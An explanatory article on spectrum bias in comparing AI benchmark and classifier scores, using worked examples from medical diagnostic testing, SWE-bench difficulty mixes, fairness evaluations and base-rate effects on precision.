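# Spectrum bias when comparing AI evaluation scores across task populations

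## How a score depends on the tasks behind it

Spectrum bias is the error of attributing a difference between two scores to the things being tested when it comes from the cases used to test them. Medical researchers described the problem in 1978 for diagnostic tests, which tend to look more accurate when a study compares very ill patients with perfectly healthy people. The same error is easy to make with AI systems. A model that answers 78% of one set of questions correctly and 61% of another may be equally able on both, if the second set has more hard questions.

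A *task population* is the set of tasks, questions or cases that a score should describe. It could be the 500 problems in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), or every bug report that a company's engineers will receive next year. Its *difficulty mix* is its proportions of easy, medium and hard tasks. A *stratum* is a group of tasks that the analyst treats as alike, such as all tasks of one difficulty level. When the task is to detect something, such as a disease or a fraudulent payment, the *base rate* is the share of cases in which it is present.

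### A score as a weighted average

Any success rate breaks down by stratum:

score = sum over strata of (share of tasks in the stratum) × (success rate in the stratum)

This is the ordinary count of successes, done group by group, so it requires no assumption about the model. A single published percentage mixes the model's success rates with each group's share, which depends only on who assembled the tasks.

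Take two invented models and two invented task populations:

| Stratum | First model succeeds on | Second model succeeds on | Share in easier mix | Share in harder mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 92% | 60% | 20% |
| Medium | 70% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Hard | 40% | 44% | 15% | 45% |

On the easier mix, the first model scores 0.60 × 90 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.15 × 40 = 77.5%. On the harder mix, it scores 0.20 × 90 + 0.35 × 70 + 0.45 × 40 = 60.5%. The score drops 17 points even though the model's ability hasn't changed. This drop is a *spectrum effect*, a real change in measured performance when the mix of cases changes. Interpreting it as a loss of ability, or using the 77.5% as a forecast for the harder tasks, is *spectrum bias*. Depending on the mix, the same model could score anything from 40% to 90%.

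Real benchmarks work the same way. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug fixes from twelve Python projects, and human annotators estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, give the resulting mix: 39% of the tasks need less than 15 minutes, 52% need between 15 minutes and an hour, 8% need one to four hours, and just three tasks need longer. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists success rates in those same four bands. OpenAI's GPT 5.5, in Vals AI's standard set-up, solved 92%, 81%, 50% and 67% of them. Weighted by the 194, 261, 42 and 3 tasks in the bands, that gives the published score of 82.6%. Tasks of under an hour supply 78 of those 82.6 points, so the score carries little information about long tasks. (The 67% means two tasks out of three.)

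Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, applied the same average to difficulty on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. A model has a success rate at every point on the scale, and its benchmark score is the average of those rates at the points where the questions lie. The researchers estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks and measured how far each benchmark was from an even spread. In ten of them, questions would have to move by at least a tenth of the scale, on average, to cover it evenly. The average move was 0.178 for the science test ScienceQA and 0.036 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of AI agents. An even spread isn't the right mix for every purpose, and Sun and colleagues defend it only as a default for when nobody has stated one. Still, a leaderboard built on one of those ten benchmarks ranks models using a strongly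 uneven weighting of difficulties that nobody may have chosen.

### When the better model scores lower

The second model in the table scores higher than the first in every stratum. But if its developer tested it on the harder mix, its total would be 0.20 × 92 + 0.35 × 72 + 0.45 × 44 = 63.4%. A reader who sees only the totals, 77.5% for the first model and 63.4% for the second, will wrongly rank the first model 14 points ahead.

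On the easier mix, the second model would have scored 79.8%, 2.3 points above the first. Its score on the harder mix is 16.4 points lower, which puts it 14.1 points behind the first model's score on the easier mix. The first model's apparent lead comes entirely from the difference in tasks.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) defines it for models as one candidate being better "in each and every case" yet worse overall, and credits Blyth with naming it in 1972 after Edward Simpson's 1951 paper. The textbook example comes from university admissions. In the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, which looked like discrimination. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives the figures for a selection of departments, and women had the higher acceptance rate in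 all but two of them. The departments are the strata in this example. Men and women applied to different mixes of departments, and some departments accepted far fewer applicants than others.

This kind of reversal can happen only if the two models are tested on different mixes of tasks. When both are tested on the same tasks, each stratum has the same share in both total scores, so a model that scores higher in every stratum must also score higher overall.

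### The same problem in medical tests

This problem arose in diagnostic testing decades before it arose with language models. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many tests had proved worthless after early optimism. They reviewed a series of studies and found two main faults. In some, the people who read the test and the people who made the true diagnosis had not worked independently. The other fault was one of spectrum. Researchers had enrolled too narrow a range of sick people, healthy people or both, which made the test look better than it was.

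Medical researchers grade such tests with a few measures that AI researchers also use for classifiers. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines the main ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that the test flags. *Specificity* is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged. *Positive predictive value*, which machine-learning researchers call precision, is the share of flagged cases that are positive. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

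Sensitivity is a weighted average over the kinds of positive case in the study, and specificity is one over the kinds of negative case. Both therefore depend on the *case mix*, which in medicine means the make-up of a group of patients. For AI, the case mix is any feature of the tasks that affects the score, including difficulty. Positive predictive value also depends directly on the base rate. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" because the variation between groups of patients is real.

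One of the two tests that Ransohoff and Feinstein used as examples measures carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance that many bowel cancers release into the blood. Gold, one of CEA's discoverers, and Goldenberg recount the test's history in *The Carcinoembryonic Antigen (CEA)*. The blood test appeared in 1969. The first data came from patients with established colon cancer and were so good that word spread that the test was definitive. Larger studies then found that it missed many early cancers and gave false positives in people with other conditions.

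Later figures show how much the test's sensitivity depends on the stage of disease. *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer*, a review in the journal *Oncology*, cites data from an earlier survey in which the test caught 36% of cancers in stages I and II, 74% in stage III and 83% in stage IV. If a hospital study enrolled 10% early-stage (I and II), 20% stage III and 70% stage IV patients, the formula would give a sensitivity of 76.5%. For the same blood test, it would give 48.3% if 70% of patients were early-stage, 20% stage III and 10% stage IV, a mix closer to what a screening program would hope to find.

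The choice of healthy participants can also distort results. In a case-control study, researchers recruit patients and healthy controls separately. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) warn in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that this tends to bring together "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". They cite a review of 184 studies in which case-control designs overstated performance about threefold, compared with studies that drew everyone from one population. Developers of medical AI often use case-control data for a first validation because it is convenient, so their early accuracy figures may be overstated too.

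Evaluators now often use a language model to judge whether an AI agent completed its task, and this judge works like a diagnostic test for success. Its false-acceptance rate, the share of failed attempts that it passes, is one minus its specificity. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports this rate for 14 such judges. On average, they wrongly accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. Part of the difference arose because the tasks came from several benchmarks and the agents failed on different ones. Adjusting for the agent and benchmark roughly halved the trend, and for most judges it was no longer clearly different from zero. Whatever the cause, a judge's error rate on one set of tasks is a poor guide to its error rate on another.

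### Which comparisons are exposed

This error can affect any comparison between scores from different tasks. It is probably least obvious when one model's results on one benchmark are broken down by subject. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office email, reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 passed 8 of 9 tasks about folders and 2 of 12 that involved writing to a calendar. The model may be bad with calendars, but the calendar tasks may also have been harder, and with so few of them, luck could explain some of the gap.

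The mix of subjects in a benchmark also affects the overall score. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 language-model benchmarks and trimmed overrepresented topics. Overall scores shifted substantially where models' performance varied by topic, but barely moved where models did about equally well across topics.

In the worked example, the models are tested on different questions. This can happen whenever developers choose their own test sets, or when a leaderboard adds questions over time and newer models are tested only on the later ones.

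Successive benchmarks are prone to spectrum bias because people build a new one when the old one has become too easy. Vals AI stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models once the top score had reached 97%. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* offers a "more difficult baseline" for the same kind of work, and Codesota's *SWE-bench* page lists GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as falling from above 70% on Verified to about 23% on Pro. This drop doesn't mean that the two models lost two-thirds of their skill, but such a gap is easier to misread when a new model appears only on the new benchmark and an old one only on the old. Difficulty may not be the only difference between the benchmarks, since Scale AI also designed Pro so that models could rely less on memorized material.

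Comparisons of people with machines run the same risk if the people answered other questions or could skip the ones they found hard. What is hard for people may also differ from what is hard for models, so a set of tasks that is mostly easy for people may not be mostly easy for a model. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US standards institute, describes an analysis of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

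When two models attempt identical tasks under identical conditions, the mix of tasks is the same for both and can't bias the comparison, but the result applies only to those tasks. NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the larger universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy include the added uncertainty from which questions ended up in the set.

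Changing the mix of tasks can even reverse the ranking of two models. Vals AI reports that Inkling Small scores 82.2% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, against 79.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. But on the 42 tasks of one to four hours, Inkling Small solved 43% and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 76%. With the three longest tasks excluded and the two shorter bands kept in their present proportion to each other, Claude Sonnet 5 takes the lead once the one-to-four-hour tasks make up about 16% of the set, roughly double their current share. Neither model leads in every stratum, so this isn't Simpson's paradox.

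That seems to be common among the strongest models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on codebases they are unlikely to know, found its two top-scoring models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, "complementary rather than ordered". Their scores across tasks correlated only moderately (0.42). On 14 tasks their scores differed by 40 points or more, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra ahead on six.

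Sun and colleagues proved that when the mix of task difficulties changes, the gap between two models' scores can shift by at most the distance between the two mixes multiplied by the fastest rate at which the gap changes along the difficulty scale. The math benchmark MATH-500, for instance, lies 0.164 from an even spread of difficulty. If the gap between two models never changes faster than 20 points over the full scale, moving from MATH-500 to an evenly spread set can shift it by at most about 3.3 points, so a five-point lead would survive the move but a two-point lead might not.

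## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

A comparison needs a target population and a claim before any statistics are calculated. Suppose the first model from the invented example serves two groups of users. Group A sends it the easier mix of requests and group B the harder mix. The model also does slightly worse for group B at each difficulty level, succeeding on 88%, 66% and 35% of easy, medium and hard requests, compared with 90%, 70% and 40% for group A. Overall, it succeeds on 77.5% of group A's requests and 56.5% of group B's.

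The raw gap of 21 points is the right evidence that users in group B get worse results, but a claim that the model is less able in group B needs a gap adjusted for the difficulty of the requests. If group A sent group B's mix of requests, its success rate would be 60.5%, so only about 4 of the 21 points come from lower success on requests of the same difficulty. The other 17 come from group B's harder mix of requests. Using the raw gap to support the claim about ability therefore overstates the model's weakness about fivefold.

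The population is easy to leave out because the usual definitions don't specify it. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* criticizes the definition of sensitivity for leaving open whether the people with the disease are a study's participants, a country's residents or all of humanity.

Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical case where the choice matters. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection, which about 10% of his patients with coughs and colds have. In a hospital study that recruited patients and controls separately, the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 97%, so a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. In a study of the general population, they were 72% and 92%, so the chance would be 50%. Both calculations are correct, but the doctor's patients resemble the people in the general-population study,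 so he should expect half of his positive results to be false.

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) starts with the same decision. A disaggregated evaluation reports a system's performance separately for different groups of people. Its designers must choose whether to show that a gap exists or look for its cause, and whether to cover people who have already encountered the system or people who may encounter it later. They must also decide whether the evaluation is exploratory or confirmatory. A confirmatory evaluation must account for everything that can affect performance, which is so hard that Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known evaluations exploratory.

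### Spectrum effect or spectrum bias

Medical researchers disagree about whether a test is biased when its performance changes with the patients. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, describe a large change that didn't come from a flawed study. The same pathologists looked for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in tissue samples from Portugal and Mozambique, and a DNA test established which patients were infected. The pathologists found the bacterium in 96.2% of infected Portuguese patients and 66.3% of infected Mozambican ones. The likely reason is that the Mozambican patients carried fewer bacteria, which made the infection easier to miss.

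Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, argued that variation like this isn't a bias if researchers analyze it properly. It does harm when researchers ignore it and publish an average that doesn't carry over to the patients a doctor sees. The paper proposed the term "spectrum effect" and recommended reporting results by stratum. Pavlou and colleagues prefer that term for a similar reason, that an estimate from a narrow range of patients is still valid for patients in that range.

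Goehring, Perrier and Morabia (2003), in *Spectrum bias*, kept both terms and gave them different meanings. Their definition uses the positive likelihood ratio:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. Goehring and colleagues call any change in sensitivity or specificity between subgroups a spectrum effect. It becomes a spectrum bias only if the subgroup's likelihood ratio differs from the ratio for all patients, because a doctor who relies on the overall ratio will then get the probability of disease wrong. (The same applies to the ratio for negative results.)

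The likelihood ratio often barely changes, because sensitivity tends to rise where specificity falls. For example, a sensitivity of 80% with a specificity of 90% gives a ratio of 8, and so does 88% with 89%. The researchers applied their method to 15 published examples and discussed three in detail. They found bias in a urine dipstick test for infection when they compared patients at high and low risk, and in electrocardiograms used to detect an enlarged heart when they compared people of different body mass. They found none in exercise electrocardiograms for coronary disease when they compared patients by age, sex or other illnesses. They concluded that spectrum effects are more common than spectrum biases.

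*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) extended this approach to several patient characteristics at once. Its data came from 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test and a more thorough examination, whose result was taken as the correct diagnosis. In routine screening, the smear had a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 94% and a likelihood ratio of 12.3. Among women referred after an earlier abnormal smear, the figures were 93%, 60% and 2.3.

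Pooling the two settings gives a positive likelihood ratio of about 8.7. In the referral clinics, 62% of the women had abnormal growths or cancer. A positive smear raised that probability to 79%, but someone using the pooled ratio would calculate 93%. This is spectrum bias in Goehring's sense. Age was only a spectrum effect, because once the model included the setting and the result of a test for human papillomavirus, age still changed sensitivity and specificity but not the likelihood ratios.

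Part of the difference between settings seems to have come from the people reading the smears. When pathologists reread them without knowing the women's histories, the setting no longer had a clear independent effect on the likelihood ratios (although age now did). So the way a test is carried out can also create a gap between subgroups. Elie and Coste used the word "bias" somewhat reluctantly, because it normally suggests a badly designed study.

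Goehring's criterion works for AI systems that return a verdict, such as a fraud detector or a language model that judges other models' work. It shows whether a "pass" is equally strong evidence in every group. A plain success rate has no likelihood ratio, so it is more useful to follow Mulherin and Miller and treat the score as valid for its own mix of tasks.

### Why the best possible predictor performs unequally

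*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows why even a model that nobody could improve can score differently across groups. A gap between groups is therefore not necessarily a defect in the model.

Some models predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will have a heart attack. The best possible (Bayes-optimal) predictor returns the true probability of the outcome given its inputs. It still makes mistakes, because the inputs rarely determine the outcome. If 60% of patients with a certain medical record will have a heart attack, predicting "yes" for all of them is right 60% of the time, and no other rule using the same record can do better.

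Suppose the best possible prediction from a patient's record is right 95% of the time when the record is clear and 60% of the time when it is unclear. If 80% of group A's records are clear, a predictor that always makes the best possible prediction has an accuracy of 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88% in that group. If only 40% of group B's records are clear, its accuracy there is 74%. With the same patients, a developer could close this 14-point gap only by collecting more informative records for group B or by making worse predictions for group A.

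In general, two groups are certain to have equal average performance on every measure only if each combination of score and true outcome makes up the same share of both groups. Pfohl and colleagues examined several ways groups can differ, and in none of them did optimal prediction guarantee equal performance on every measure.

### Which variable explains the gap

Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four simple kinds of difference between groups, which can also occur together:

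- *Covariate shift*: the inputs differ, but the same inputs carry the same chance of the outcome. One clinic has older patients than another, but a 70-year-old with a given blood pressure is equally likely to have a heart attack at either.
- *Outcome shift*: the inputs are distributed alike, but the same inputs carry different chances because of something that nobody recorded. Patients at two clinics match in age and blood pressure, but more of them smoke at one clinic and the records leave out smoking.
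- *Label shift*: the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms, and only the base rate differs. Flu is more common in one town than in another but causes the same symptoms in both.
- *Presentation shift*: the base rate is the same, but the condition looks different. A rash is equally common in people with light and dark skin but shows up differently in photographs.

An analyst can try to explain a gap between groups by comparing them at equal values of a *control variable*. If the gap disappears, the groups' difference in that variable explains it. Pfohl and colleagues worked out when this succeeds for three control variables: the inputs, the true label and the model's score.

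| Kind of difference | What explains the gap if the model isn't told the group | What explains it for the best predictor that is told the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | Inputs (or the score, if the model is optimal) | Inputs or score |
| Label shift | True label | Score |
| Outcome shift | None of the three | Score |
| Presentation shift | None of the three | Score |

Under covariate shift, two patients with identical inputs get the same score and face the same risk, whichever group they belong to. The model therefore does equally well for both, and the group averages can differ only because the groups have different mixes of inputs.

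Under label shift, people with flu have the same spread of symptoms in both towns, and so do people without flu. Each group therefore gets the same spread of scores in both towns, so sensitivity and specificity don't change between them. Accuracy and positive predictive value can still differ, because they depend on the proportion of people who have flu. If the model also takes the town as an input, it will give higher scores for the same symptoms where flu is common. More people will then test positive there, with and without flu, so sensitivity will be higher and specificity lower than in the other town.

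When the best predictor takes group into account, a score of 30% means a 30% chance of the outcome in every group. People with equal scores then have equal chances, and any remaining gap in the averages comes from the share of each group with high, middling or low scores. This holds for all four kinds of difference, but only if the scores are right for each group.

Reweighting a benchmark by difficulty, as in the invented example, assumes covariate shift, with difficulty standing in for the inputs. It treats a hard task from group B as interchangeable with a hard task from group A. If group B's hard tasks also differ in some way the difficulty label doesn't capture, part of the adjusted gap still comes from the tasks.

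### The simulation and the census data

To test whether a variable could explain the gap between one group's performance and the whole population's, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the population so that its distribution of that variable matches the group's. They then subtract the reweighted performance from the group's actual performance. A result near zero means the variable can explain the gap.

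They first tried this on artificial data, where they knew the cause of every gap. For each kind of difference, they generated 70,000 cases, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the other 20,000. In the label-shift data, for instance, the outcome occurred in 50% of one group and 10% of the other. They compared models trained without group membership as an input, models trained with it, and separate models for each group. The results largely matched the theory. Controlling for the true label, for example, generally removed the gap only under label shift, and then only for models trained without group membership.

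Controlling for the inputs also removed the gap in a case where doing so shouldn't count as explaining it. The researchers moved the groups' inputs so far apart that the inputs nearly identified the group. Few cases from one group then resembled any from the other, so the reweighted population consisted mostly of the group's own cases. The gap vanished even though the groups also differed in how inputs related to outcomes. Comparisons between languages risk the same problem. A Finnish prompt is identifiable as Finnish from its text, so controlling for the full text would compare Finnish prompts with other Finnish prompts.

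The real data came from the American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau, and covered California from 2013 to 2018. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, using about 950,000 records. The other was to predict whether a person on a low income had public health insurance, using about 729,000 records. Base rates varied by race and ethnicity. The share earning above $50,000 ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people, and the share with public insurance ranged from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people.

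For income, the inputs explained much of the gap between groups, and adding a person's race or ethnicity improved the model's predictions only slightly. For insurance, the inputs generally didn't explain the gaps, and adding race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. The groups therefore differ in something related to insurance that the other inputs don't capture. The test can't identify what that is, and nobody knows the true causal structure behind these data, but an analyst can still conclude that adjusting for the recorded inputs won't make the groups comparable on the insurance task.

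### How adjustment can hide a bad model

Pfohl and colleagues derived most of their results for the best possible predictor, and they warn that an adjusted comparison can mislead when the model is worse than that predictor. Under covariate shift, a terrible model that isn't given the group will show no gap after controlling for the inputs, just as a perfect one would, because its predictions are equally bad for people in either group who have the same inputs.

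Suppose a medical model had few older patients in its training data, and it makes errors on 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones in both group A and group B. Older patients make up 20% of group A and 70% of group B, so the groups' error rates are 14% and 24%. Adjusting for age reduces this 10-point gap to zero. But if a better model could reduce the error rate for older patients to 12%, the groups' error rates would be 10.4% and 11.4%, a gap of only one point. The other nine points came from poor training that a developer could fix, which the adjusted comparison doesn't show.

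Controlling for the score has a similar weakness, since a poorly fitted model can give scores that mean the same thing in every group and still treat some groups badly. In the census data, the smallest group combined Native American, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. On the income task, this group's scores didn't match its outcomes the way other groups' scores did. Adding race and ethnicity to the model's inputs didn't fix this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the shared model fitted this group poorly because the group made up so little of the data.

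For this reason, they recommend publishing adjusted comparisons alongside the ordinary results by group, and choosing control variables using knowledge of how the data arose. Running a stronger model on the same cases is also an easy check. If it makes fewer errors than the original model, mainly in the strata where group B is concentrated, the original model was part of the problem.

### Controlling for too much

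Controlling for a variable can also hide the difference a comparison is meant to find. Suppose a developer translates 100 English questions into another language and tests a model on both versions. To measure difficulty, the developer counts how often a panel of other models solves each question in each language. In English, 70 questions are rated easy and 30 hard. The panel is weak in the other language, so only 40 are rated easy and 60 hard. The developer's model solves 90% of "easy" questions and 50% of "hard" ones in both languages, so controlling for difficulty hides the gap between its overall scores of 78% in English and 66% in the other language.

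Adjusting for difficulty wipes out the 12-point gap, and the developer could announce that the model is equally able in both languages. But the questions are the same. Thirty of them became "hard" only because models are bad at the language, so the adjustment has removed the weakness it was supposed to measure. If the developer gives each question its English rating in both languages, the mixes are identical and the gap stays at 12 points. (Results from native speakers would show whether a poor translation had made some questions harder for everyone.)

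Statisticians call a variable like this a mediator, because the cause acts through it. Weakness in the language raises the difficulty rating, so controlling for the rating blocks the path from that weakness to the score. A safer measure of difficulty would stay the same if the model were strong in the language.

The claim also affects which controls are appropriate. Barocas and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that does worse for one gender because it handles certain hairstyles badly. They consider it reasonable to attribute the gap to gender, since the link between gender and hairstyle is real and will also exist among users. Controlling for hairstyle would help an engineer find the fault, but it would not be a good reason to say that the system works equally well for everyone. Their other example, a US government test of face-recognition systems, calls for an adjustment. The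 systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian, and the cause may have been that the time between photographs differed across groups. That difference would be an accident of how the photographs were collected, and there is no reason to expect it in actual use.

Holding a factor constant can hide a difference between groups. Poor lighting hurts face detection more for people with darker skin, so an evaluation that uses only well-lit photographs will miss that gap. But holding a factor constant can also help explain a difference. When researchers tested five commercial speech-recognition systems on Black and white speakers saying the same words, the systems still made more errors for the Black speakers. Differences in vocabulary couldn't explain that, so the fault probably lay in how the systems processed sound.

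### What people experience and what causes it

A dispute over chest X-rays shows what each kind of gap can be used for. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that AI models were more likely to label ill patients "no finding", meaning free of disease, if the patients came from historically underserved groups. They concluded that the models systematically underdiagnosed these groups. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the groups also differed in age and in how common each disease was. In one of the datasets, "no finding" applied to 7–9% of women over 40 and 14–21% of women under 40, depending on race. A single decision threshold would then produce unequal error rates even if disease looked the same on X-rays from every group.

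Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, put this to the test. They resampled the test images from two datasets so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and similar base rates:

| Dataset and measure | Black patients, raw | White patients, raw | Black patients, adjusted | White patients, adjusted |
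| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert: wrongly labeled "no finding" | 23% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR: wrongly labeled "no finding" | 25% | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| CheXpert: fluid around the lungs detected | 71% | 77% | 72% | 78% |
| MIMIC-CXR: fluid around the lungs detected | 79% | 84% | 80% | 85% |

The "no finding" gap disappeared in one dataset and shrank from six points to one in the other, so it came mostly from which patients were in the test sets. The gap in detecting fluid didn't change. Age and base rates don't explain it, and Glocker and colleagues couldn't establish what does. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found higher error rates for patients under 40 and over 65 on a measure that doesn't depend on how common disease is, so base rates can't explain those gaps either.

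The case for raw gaps is that they reflect the errors patients would actually face. If a hospital had used the model on patients like those in the original test set, it would have wrongly cleared more of its ill Black patients, whatever the reason. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge the argument that the cause may not matter clinically when the harm is the same. Raw gaps also leave an analyst less room to explain a problem away by choosing convenient controls.

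However, developers can't tell from a raw gap what to fix. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that developers can address differences in age or base rate by changing decision thresholds or reweighting the training data. If doctors had missed disease more often in one group and their mistakes had entered the training labels, experts would need to relabel the images. Raw scores can also hide a weakness through Simpson's paradox. If group B in the opening example had sent the easier requests and group A the harder ones, group B would have had the higher score.

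Neither kind of gap is reliable if the test labels are wrong. When the labels include doctors' mistakes, a model that has learned the same mistakes is scored as correct, and a model that detects a disease the doctors missed is scored as wrong. Resampling by age or base rate can't correct these labeling errors.

Claims about how a system treats groups of people usually need both the raw and the adjusted gap, since the people affected need to know how large the gap is and the developers need to know where it comes from. A hospital deciding whether to use an unmodified model on its own patients next month can rely on the raw results. When developers have tested two models on different benchmarks, the adjusted gap is what matters, because no user experiences the difference between the two published scores.

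## Checking base rates and how clear-cut the cases are

After choosing a population and a claim, an analyst should check whether the two sets of tasks have the same base rate. Several common measures change with the base rate even when the system handles each case the same way.

Suppose a company's classifier flags 90% of harmful requests to its chatbot (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). On a test set of 10,000 requests, half of them harmful, it flags 4,500 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones. But if only 1% of real users' requests are harmful, it will flag 90 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones out of 10,000.

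| Measure | 50% of requests harmful | 1% of requests harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |

Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Two formulas give the effect of the base rate:

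precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)

Precision falls sharply because there are now 99 harmless requests for every harmful one, so even a 5% error rate on harmless requests produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Accuracy rises slightly because the classifier's error rate is lower on harmless requests, which now make up 99% of the total. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

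Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, give an example in which a test's accuracy varies widely with the share of patients who have the disease. In a study of 350 patients, an exercise electrocardiogram had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 91% for coronary disease. Its accuracy was 71% in this group, where 65% of patients had the disease, a share the researchers had set by choosing whom to include. With the same sensitivity and specificity, accuracy would be 89% in a group where 5% of patients have the disease and 63% where 90% do.

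These shifts can reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival's classifier has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 98%, both higher than the company's, but its developer tested it on requests of which only 5% were harmful. Its F1 would be 0.80, and a reader who compared this with the company's 0.92 would pick the worse classifier. If 1% of requests were harmful in both tests, the rival's F1 would be 0.47 and the company's 0.26.

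Developers often publish precision and sensitivity (which machine-learning researchers call recall) but leave out specificity. If they also give the base rate, a reader can recover it:

1 − specificity = sensitivity × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The rival's false positive rate is 0.92 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.292 ÷ 0.708) = 2%, so its specificity is 98%. The reader can then put that specificity into the precision formula with any base rate.

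For detectors of attacks on language models, the base rate in use is usually far below the one in the test set. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Their strongest detector had an F1 of almost 0.99 on the main test. Its precision would be 89.3% if a tenth of inputs were attacks, but 7.0% if one input in 1,000 was. (At one in 100, the formula gives 43%.)

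*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules. It measures how many attacks a detector catches when it flags as few as 0.1% of harmless prompts. The paper uses such a strict limit because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks in practice, so small reductions in false alarms save providers a lot of labor. Even at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the detector caught nearly all of them, about half of its flags would be false.

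### The guessing floor

Multiple-choice tests need a similar correction. A model that answers at random will score 25% with four options and 10% with ten. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its score is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*, where *g* is the chance of guessing correctly. Solving for *k* gives the corrected score:

corrected score = (*p* − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*)

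Corrected for guessing, a score of 55% with four options becomes (0.55 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 40%. A score of 46% with ten options becomes (0.46 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, which is also 40%. The nine-point difference between the published scores comes entirely from the number of options.

The correction matters less for high scores. A score of 90% becomes 86.7% with four answer options and 88.9% with ten. The correction also increases the random error in a score by a third with four options and doubles it for yes-or-no questions, so it takes more questions to establish a small gap between corrected scores.

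The correction crudely assumes that a model guesses blindly on every question it can't answer. Suppose a model can answer 40% of four-option questions and can rule out two options on each of the others. It will score 70% on average, which corrects to 60% because the formula counts some of its correct guesses as questions it could answer. Ten-option questions may also be harder for reasons other than luck, such as more tempting wrong answers, so setting the chance score to zero on both tests doesn't make them equally difficult.

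When one answer is correct more often than the others, the baseline is the score from always giving that answer. If "yes" is correct for 70% of a test's questions, a model that scores 75% does only slightly better than always answering yes. A score of 70% is more impressive on a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers.

### Cases near the decision line

If sensitivity and specificity never changed, an analyst would only need to convert both systems' results to the same base rate. Medical students usually learn that these measures don't change. The tutorial *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them "inherently stable measures of test performance for all intents and purposes" and treats the exceptions as an advanced topic.

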